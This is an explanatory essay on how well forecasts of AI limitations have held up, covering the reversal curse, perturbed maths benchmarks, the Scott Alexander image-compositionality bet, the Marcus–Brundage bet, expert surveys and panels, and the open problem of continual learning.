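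Andrew Lampinen and colleagues still found the reversal curse after conventional training when they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025). They too could reduce it by adding restatements of the facts to the training data. Users now notice the weakness less because a model that can search the web may find the answer and add it to its prompt. The reversal curse persists under a common training method, but researchers know several ways to reduce it, and developers can decide whether the extra training is worth the cost.

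### School maths with the details changed

Four of the six *Illusion of Thinking* researchers had earlier worked on *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which tested whether models had really learned to solve school maths problems. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on these than on the originals. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that many of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

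A second alteration, adding a remark irrelevant to the answer, lowered accuracy more. For example, one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65% for the weakest models, and by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models.

Later tests on harder problems found a similar weakness. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small changes to difficult problems so that the original method no longer worked. Models often used the original method anyway, and the accuracy of o1-mini, another early reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points.

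The best models of 2026 seem much less sensitive to such changes, at least on easy questions. They did fairly well on Humanity's First Exam even under its strict rule, which covers altered versions of each question, and most of the errors came from misread images. This suggests that the failure has faded as models have improved, although the exam is not a repeat of *GSM-Symbolic*. Researchers traced the reversal curse to a single cause, but nobody has done so for this failure.

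### Surveys of the research on failures

In *LLLMs* (2025), Aida Kostikova and colleagues surveyed research on the limitations of LLMs. They used software to pick out 14,648 relevant papers from about 250,000 published between 2022 and early 2025. Reasoning was the most common subject, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. By 2025, more than 30% of papers about LLMs dealt with limitations.

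These counts measure what researchers study, which is a poor guide to which failures persist. Reasoning could remain the most popular subject even if models improved greatly, because researchers write harder tests as models improve. Researchers also have more reason to publish a new failure than to check whether an old one still occurs, so the literature adds new failures faster than it records that old ones have been overcome.

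The survey of reasoning failures by Song, Han and Goodman is more useful for this purpose because it sorts failures by type and looks for causes. Its three types are fundamental failures, failures specific to one application, and robustness problems, in which a small change to a question changes the answer. The survey attributes the reversal curse to training in one direction. Robustness problems recur across mathematics, programming and theory of mind, and they persist even though models now handle many of the examples that first made them known. However, much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, so the survey is better for identifying weaknesses to retest than for showing that the newest models still have them.

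### When a failure is informative

A published failure is most informative about later models if it also occurs on unpublished cases. Researchers can generate any number of new cases with random labels and templates, but they must check that these are solvable and no harder than the originals. The River Crossing experiment included unsolvable cases, and the new cases in *GSM-Symbolic* were arguably harder than the originals.

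Testers should also try seriously to get the model to succeed, and report what they tried. A score from one long answer with no tools measures performance in a set-up that few users would choose for a puzzle with a thousand moves. Trying several remedies also helps to show why the model fails. Results with the algorithm supplied suggested that models were failing at execution, and tests with shorter answers showed that lack of room was not the whole explanation. Voting then separated scattered errors from positions where the model was consistently wrong.

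Forecasts are more reliable when the cause of a failure is known. If the cause is part of the model's design and every known remedy is hard to apply, the failure will probably last until developers change the design. If a remedy is easy to apply, as with labelled digits, forecasters have reason to expect the failure to disappear. Without an explanation, they have to rely mostly on base rates and trends.

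Finally, researchers need to check whether the failure persists in later models, and rerunning the published examples is not enough. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different positions in the checkers puzzle, so a new model might solve every position that o4-mini failed and still have the same kind of weakness on others. The original *Illusion of Thinking* experiment tested models from only one period. To find out whether the collapse would last, researchers would have to give each new generation fresh puzzles with the same rules, tools and budget, and record how far it gets. If several generations failed at about the same length despite strong elicitation, that would be good evidence of a limitation of the method. If the length kept growing, the collapse would show only how far models had got in 2025.

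## Bets, surveys and forecasting panels

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor about a limitation with no agreed fix. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the pieces but often put them in the wrong places. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole.

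Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to go away within a few months. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world. Truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. Neither had demonstrated a mechanism, since Alexander was extrapolating from earlier models and Vitor was relying on his diagnosis of DALL-E 2's failure.

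Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image model five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
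- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two men disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

| Date | Model | Score | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1/5 | Staff of Surge, a data-labelling company |
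| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander alone |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander first claimed victory in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, where he gave Imagen three out of five. His readers objected that the pictures were still not quite right, so Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, asked his staff to judge them. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the farmer, who was a robot because Imagen would not generate people, did not look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim.

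Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was much too early. Even by his own count, the models took two and a half years to get three scenes right. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that 85 forecasters were also too optimistic. They gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen that year, but DALL-E 3 finished one picture short. Alexander cites a lower figure of 62% from prediction markets.

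After the bet was made, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), by James Betker and colleagues, reported that image models follow prompts better when they train on detailed, machine-written captions instead of the vague ones that accompany most pictures on the web. DALL-E 3 used this method. OpenAI later built image generation into the language model itself with GPT-4o. Alexander forecast the outcome correctly, and he was roughly right that better handling of language would help. But he had also expected the successful model to be much bigger and "otherwise basically no different", and the methods had changed too.

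The terms were easier than they sound. If a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the chance of success on three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. Such a model would probably win the bet even though 90% of its pictures were wrong. GPT-4o did far better, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model that was right one time in ten would do this about once in 100,000 attempts.

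### Marcus's lists of failures

Alexander was confident in 2022 because GPT-3 had succeeded on most of the prompts he tried from Gary Marcus's list of GPT-2 failures. Marcus had published the list of simple prompts in January 2020. In one, GPT-2 was given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and completed it with a total of five. In *My Bet*, Alexander tried nine of the prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. He also tried a similar example alongside each and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the published ones.

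Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published a second list in August 2020, of GPT-3's failures. Alexander tried six of these on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of six. He deducted half a mark for a story in which a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit and only partly reconsiders.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, answered that he had never cared about particular strings of words, only about general weaknesses such as poor physical and social reasoning, which he thought remained. Davis also noticed that the retest was biased, because Alexander had tried only prompts that the old model failed and so could not have found any that the new model had started to get wrong. Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions and found a more modest improvement, with some backsliding.

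This kind of bias can be large because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly half the time. If a tester picks six questions that the model failed today and asks them again tomorrow, the unchanged model will average three right and will get four or more right about a third of the time. A score of 4.5 out of 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement, although nobody now doubts that later models did improve.

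Alexander conceded that later models' success on Marcus's examples could not prove Marcus wrong, because a programmer could fix one flaw after another in ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, without giving it anything like human intelligence. He claimed only that the examples had not captured whatever Marcus thought was missing, since the next model usually got them right.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disagreed about what the failures meant. If GPT-2 could answer 20% of all reasoning questions and GPT-3 could answer 40%, he asked why a later model should not answer 100%. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody thinks that five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that adults have. This argument is a good reply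 to anyone who infers a missing faculty from silly mistakes. It gives much less reason to expect scores to keep rising to 100%, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50.

Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first AGI would need no further paradigm shift beyond extras such as sensors and longer inputs. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave a 90% chance that a shift was necessary, and less than 20% that scaling the existing kinds of network would be enough. Alexander's estimate implies a 60% chance that a shift is needed, so both thought it more likely than not. Their forecasts will be hard to score because they never agreed on what a paradigm shift is. Marcus would count a system in which the language model is one component among several, with a memory for symbolic statements that it can read and write. Today's models search the web, run programs and keep notes, which comes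 fairly close. But optimists such as Aschenbrenner had also expected models to gain tools, and didn't regard this as a concession.

### Does passing the prompts prove the skill?

Alexander announced his win in 2025 and described the bet as being about whether AI would "master" image compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that prompts that have been public for three years may be in the training data and that developers can add similar examples to fix a known embarrassment. Success on a few prompts also doesn't establish a general ability. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He thinks the weakness is built into LLMs and predicted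 that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

If developers had merely patched the five prompts, GPT-4o should have failed on new prompts of the same difficulty. Marcus provides some evidence that it didn't, reporting that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene about as complicated as those in the bet. The stage scene, which it failed, is harder because it has five figures in a set order, each with an odd feature, while the scenes in the bet had only a few details to combine. A model with a real but limited ability would pass the easier prompts and fail the harder one, so we can't infer from that failure whether anyone patched the originals. Testing for patching would take dozens of unpublished prompts with the same number of parts as the originals.

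Marcus has a stronger case when he denies mastery, and Alexander supplies evidence for it. Alexander asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model still could not get everything right. Alexander compares this to a person who hears a long instruction once and cannot remember all of it. He expects models to overcome this limitation by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and then drawing the rest. In 2025 this mechanism was only a proposal, and he admitted he could not prove the comparison.

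The prediction for 2027 has a loose standard. Marcus found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, but someone who tries one prompt a minute will find about six failures an hour in a model that is right 90% of the time, and more by choosing prompts that look difficult. So he could be right about the counterexamples even if people found the model reliable for most purposes. The counterexamples also wouldn't show that their cause is inherent in LLMs. A fairer test would generate random scenes with two or more relations between objects, and record each year how many relations the best model can handle in a fixed number of tries. If the number kept rising, that would support Alexander's view that machines and people differ in degree. If it stopped rising for several generations of models, Marcus's explanation would be much more plausible.

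### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has also made a bet with a stricter standard. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At those stakes, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus asked readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds.

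Four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two require expert skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Another is turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Because there are only seven other tasks, Brundage needs at least one of these three to reach eight.

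A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate systems would not count. These rules avoid some problems of the image bet, since the judges can choose new films and new games. But whether writing is "Pulitzer-caliber" is largely a matter of taste, and that judgment could decide the bet.

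In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, judged him correct and said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The bet remains open. Progress in 2026 has been fastest in mathematics and in learning unfamiliar puzzles, which improves Brundage's position on some tasks, but nobody has yet asked the judges to assess AI on all ten.

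### What the surveys ask

A bet records the views of two people, who may be unusual. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey along with a report by 24 experienced researchers. They worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The sample was 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

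The question behind the 76% figure covered all current approaches and set no date, but people often cite the figure as a verdict on LLMs, as in The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 after one new idea would have given the same answer, "unlikely", as one who expected it in 2130. The answer also depended on what respondents counted as current. Training models to reason at length was only just becoming common while the panel worked, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it was more scaling or something new.

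The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) to forecast the dates of AI developments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For that round, the institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human work.

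The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption. News reports usually quote 2050 without mentioning this assumption. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

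A question about what panelists will agree on can be resolved clearly, but forecasters must then predict opinion as well as AI progress. An earlier round offered three scenarios for 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), an online critique, objected that even the "slow progress" scenario described something close to AGI. Anyone who expected less than that had no scenario to choose.

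Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164 in 2022.

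Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, although the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The main difference is that one question was about tasks and the other about occupations, which consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every occupation too. Some respondents may have pictured whole jobs more vividly than lists of tasks. Whatever the reason for the gap, the researchers surveyed did not have one settled belief about the date. Other changes in wording moved the median by 10 to 15 years.

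The latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 participants. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI said in September 2026 that one of its models had solved such a problem. Mathematicians are still checking the proof, and this could take years. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

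The International AI Safety Report gives no central date and treats a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. This range fairly reflects how much the report's contributors disagree, and it is useful to a government that has to prepare for all three. But because the report gives no probabilities, none of these outcomes would prove it wrong, so it can't be used to establish a track record.

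### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

Some recent forecasts can now be compared with results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year in advance. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
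|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

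These forecasts were good on several benchmarks, even though few of the forecasters could have known which methods would raise the scores. It helped that OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure and partly because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

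Over longer periods, many experts have predicted slower progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters and the public. The best score reached 53% by the end of 2025. After another round of questions, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

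The same happened with METR's time horizons. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons double every 196 days over the long run, and at that rate going from 3.1 to 8 hours would take about nine months. The comparison is rough, because that rate is for 50% success and METR has trouble measuring long tasks. Still, the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, and superforecasters, who said 2028, must have expected a milder slowdown.

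Enthusiasts have often predicted advances too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI overtaking people in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the project estimated progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90% of that pace. An event that the scenario placed 30 months after its publication in April 2025 would take 45 months at two-thirds of the pace and arrive in early 2029, while at 70% to 90% it would arrive in 2028. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

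*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the notable claims it checked were too optimistic. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the review marked false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. If the September 2026 proof holds, he was nine months too early, a much smaller error than the median researcher's.

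These verdicts differ partly because they cover different forecasters. The yearly review collects striking short-term claims and acknowledges that most come from people who expect a lot from AI. Todd concentrates on panels and surveys, and on benchmarks where progress was quick. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Over the same two years, experts underestimated progress on well-defined tests, while enthusiasts expected machines to replace people at whole jobs too soon.

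Some crowd forecasts have moved later. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be announced. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. By December 2024 it was 2031, and by July 2026 it was October 2032. The date had moved later almost as fast as time passed, so AGI seemed about as far away as it had in December 2024, even though models had set records in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the forecasters are probably more interested in AI than most people, and that the question requires skill at robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects. A delay in robotics could therefore make the date later even if software improved on schedule.

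Vague forecasts can't be graded this way. The investor Nathan Benaich grades his own predictions every year in his *State of AI Report*. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), reports that in the latest grading, two of ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. The last of Benaich's new predictions is "AGI 2027", which he does not define. Lee asks how anyone will grade it in a year's time.

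### What an opinion adds

When respondents don't know how to overcome a limitation, their forecasts can still contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. A researcher may know of a dozen failed attempts that nobody published, or of a promising result inside a company. Averaging many answers also cancels out individual quirks. It does not cancel errors that everyone shares. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of

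n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 475 respondents and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about ten. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors are surely correlated, and a survey of thousands would be hardly any better.

The majority view should also count as evidence only to the extent that researchers are more likely to hold it if it is true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that most researchers would doubt scaling if it is insufficient, and a 40% chance that they would doubt it even if it is sufficient, because experts are often wary of simple solutions. The likelihood ratio is 2, so learning of their doubts should raise an undecided person's probability that scaling is insufficient from 50% to 67%. These figures are illustrative, but treating a 76% majority as near-proof requires believing that researchers would hardly ever doubt a method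 that was going to work.

We also can't use a good short-term record to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The two groups agreed fairly closely about next year's benchmark scores but disagreed about what high scores would mean. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, instead of looking for a consensus.

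For a limitation with no known remedy, the reasons behind a forecast are more useful than the average date. Others can check a respondent's reasoning if it names the obstacle and includes a prediction of what models will be able to do in a year if it is right. Vitor's diagnosis that image models lacked a model of the world became useful once he agreed to five prompts and a deadline. Researchers can't test an unexplained forecast of 2050 for more than twenty years.

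## A limitation still open: learning after deployment

*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) defines continual learning as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. People do this whenever they get better at a job. LLMs do nearly all of their lasting learning before release, and nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose model that keeps learning as a new employee does. Several AI researchers have made public forecasts about continual learning, and one predicted that it would be solved in 2026.

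### Why a released model stops learning

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers freeze the weights when they release a model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change its weights. A chatbot can remember a user's name a month later only because other software saved the name and put it back into the prompt.

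Developers could simply continue the training, but changing the weights to fit new material can ruin what they stored before. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in LLMs. A model with only two weights shows how it works. Let its output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the model has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1) by setting both weights to 1. Now it has to learn to answer 0 when the input is (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this answer, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would give both correct answers, and training on the two cases together would have produced them.

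The toy model could store both facts, but it forgot one because the new training left out the old case. Mixing old examples with new ones, which researchers call replay, prevents much of this forgetting. But a developer who wanted a model to learn something every day would have to keep repeating a good part of its earlier training, which is expensive.

People manage without this, so the brain again shows that a solution is possible. Engineers can also try to copy the brain's division of labour. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

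### Context, notes and retraining

Models do learn during a conversation, from the text in their context window, which is all the text they can take into account at once. A few examples there can teach a model a new writing style. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote essays with an LLM, he found that its first suggestions were bad, but that they became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

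Software can save some of this as notes. Chatbots keep summaries of what users have told them, and programming assistants reread a file of instructions at the start of each session. When a session gets too long, the assistant may replace most of it with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undid his hard-won improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

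Periodic retraining changes a model's weights. The developer collects new data, trains the model on it for a while, tests the result and releases a new version to everybody. This can bring the model's knowledge up to date, but a user who corrects a mistake can't expect the model to have learned from it by the next day.

Continual learning would combine the speed of learning in context with the permanence of retraining. Some researchers use the term only for changes to a model's weights, while others use it for any system that gets better at its work and stays better. A model with frozen weights that keeps excellent notes could meet the second definition, so forecasters who use different definitions may disagree about whether it has solved the problem.

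### A major obstacle, or easier than it looks?

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models' work 5 out of 10. His human editors also started out imperfect, but became very good by noticing what his audience liked. He compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next beginner.

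Patel was willing to bet at even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. He saw no obvious way to build this into current models, but thought seven years was a long time, because GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. That comparison is generous, since it relies on one of the fastest periods in the field's history to predict the next seven years. The saxophone example also favors his side, because nobody can learn breath control by reading. Much of what an office worker learns can be written down, and an LLM that reads those notes is not starting as a beginner.

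Other researchers share his view that something basic is missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing, The Decoder (2025) reported. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company to work on a related weakness. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that models don't have a very good way to update their knowledge after they fail.

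Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In an interview that premiered on 30 July 2025, he said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Transformer quotes him without the "maybe". He recalled that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, before reinforcement learning overcame it. He also suggested training models with an inner loop for learning within a task and an outer loop for learning across tasks.

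Reasoning is a single precedent, chosen after it had turned out well. Developers could train models to reason because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem and reward the model millions of times. Patel's problem is different because no computer can check whether a video has the pacing he likes, and he might comment on only a few videos a week. Amodei did not say what his evidence was, so outsiders couldn't weigh it.

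In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. Sholto Douglas, his colleague at Anthropic, had gone further, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes Douglas's prediction, and gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) places it on the No Priors podcast, but neither reports any test of what would count as satisfying. Both men may have seen promising results that nobody else has, and they also have an interest in people believing that such results exist.

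Replying to Patel, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario gave even odds that this limitation would be overcome by the end of 2028. He agreed with Patel about most other things, but expected AI to become better than any human programmer by early 2028 and then to speed up research so much that innovations otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within months. His forecast therefore depends on AI removing the limitation, and he would have little reason to keep the 2028 date if automated research turned out to be slow.

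Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Patel was wrong to treat human learning as fundamentally different. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He said current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once they are being trained to satisfy that judgment, and learn less from each example. He wrote that both weaknesses were shrinking, and that some ordinary extra training would probably have been enough for Patel's own podcasting tasks.

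Greenblatt's reply shows that "continual learning" covers at least three problems: keeping old knowledge, learning a lot from a little feedback, and knowing what is worth learning. Patel and Tworek mostly complain about the last two, which a remedy for forgetting would not solve.

### Better notebooks

External memory is the least ambitious remedy and the most widely used. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Newer systems use models trained to manage their own notes. In Context-Folding, for example, the model handles each subtask separately and keeps only a short summary, which cuts the text it must hold at any moment to about a tenth. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum post, compares such systems to the diaries and whiteboards of people who cannot form new memories.

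Video games give some idea of how much notebooks can help a model. In May 2025 Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Claude's struggles with Pokémon seemed to come mainly from how it used its memory system. A year later Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, after about 112,000 steps and several months of play. In June 2026 a newer model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports both results and counts them as meeting a forecast that ruled out special training for the game and allowed only general-purpose supporting software.

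Pokémon is an old game, though, with many guides online, so the models may have learned much of what they needed before they started. Planned Obsolescence had set a harder test with a newer game, *Slay the Spire 2*. An AI would have to do as well as a top player who had practised for 50 hours, with similar time to practise and no guides in its training data. In January the blog gave this a 20% chance of happening in 2026. By mid-August, the agents in the best-known attempt had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with software built specially for the game. That is well below a top player's standard, although the agents probably had less practice than the test allows.

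### Changing a few weights

Another approach lets training continue but protects most of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a matrix of weights W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, B and A together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Google lets its cloud customers adapt Gemini models this way. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Dan Biderman and colleagues, compared this method with ordinary training on programming and mathematics. LoRA protected more of the models' old knowledge, but this made it harder to add new knowledge.

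Jessy Lin and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model had a large bank of memory slots and used only a few of them for each input. To teach it new facts, the researchers updated only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on older questions fell by 89% after ordinary training, 71% after LoRA and only 11% with their method, although it learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

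An 11% loss is small if it happens once, but if each of ten updates caused the same percentage loss, only 31% (0.89¹⁰) of the original score would remain. A method that looks good after one update may therefore be useless for a model that has to learn every week, so tests need to include long sequences of updates.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used factory data from the engineering company Bosch to train models that predict when machines will need maintenance. Over five years, the data came to include 25 product configurations. Each new configuration required more training, but the models still had to work for the old ones. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary extra training and a separate model for each configuration. Forgetting was therefore manageable over a long sequence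 of real industrial data. But these models did only one kind of task, while an AI assistant in an office has to learn many kinds and stay good at everything else.

### Memory that trains while it works

Google researchers have proposed a more thorough change. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small neural network M that serves as a memory and goes on training while the model reads. The system turns each piece of text into a key k and a value v, and M learns to produce the value when given the key. Its error is

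ℓ = |M(k) − v|²

and it updates its weights by the rules

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

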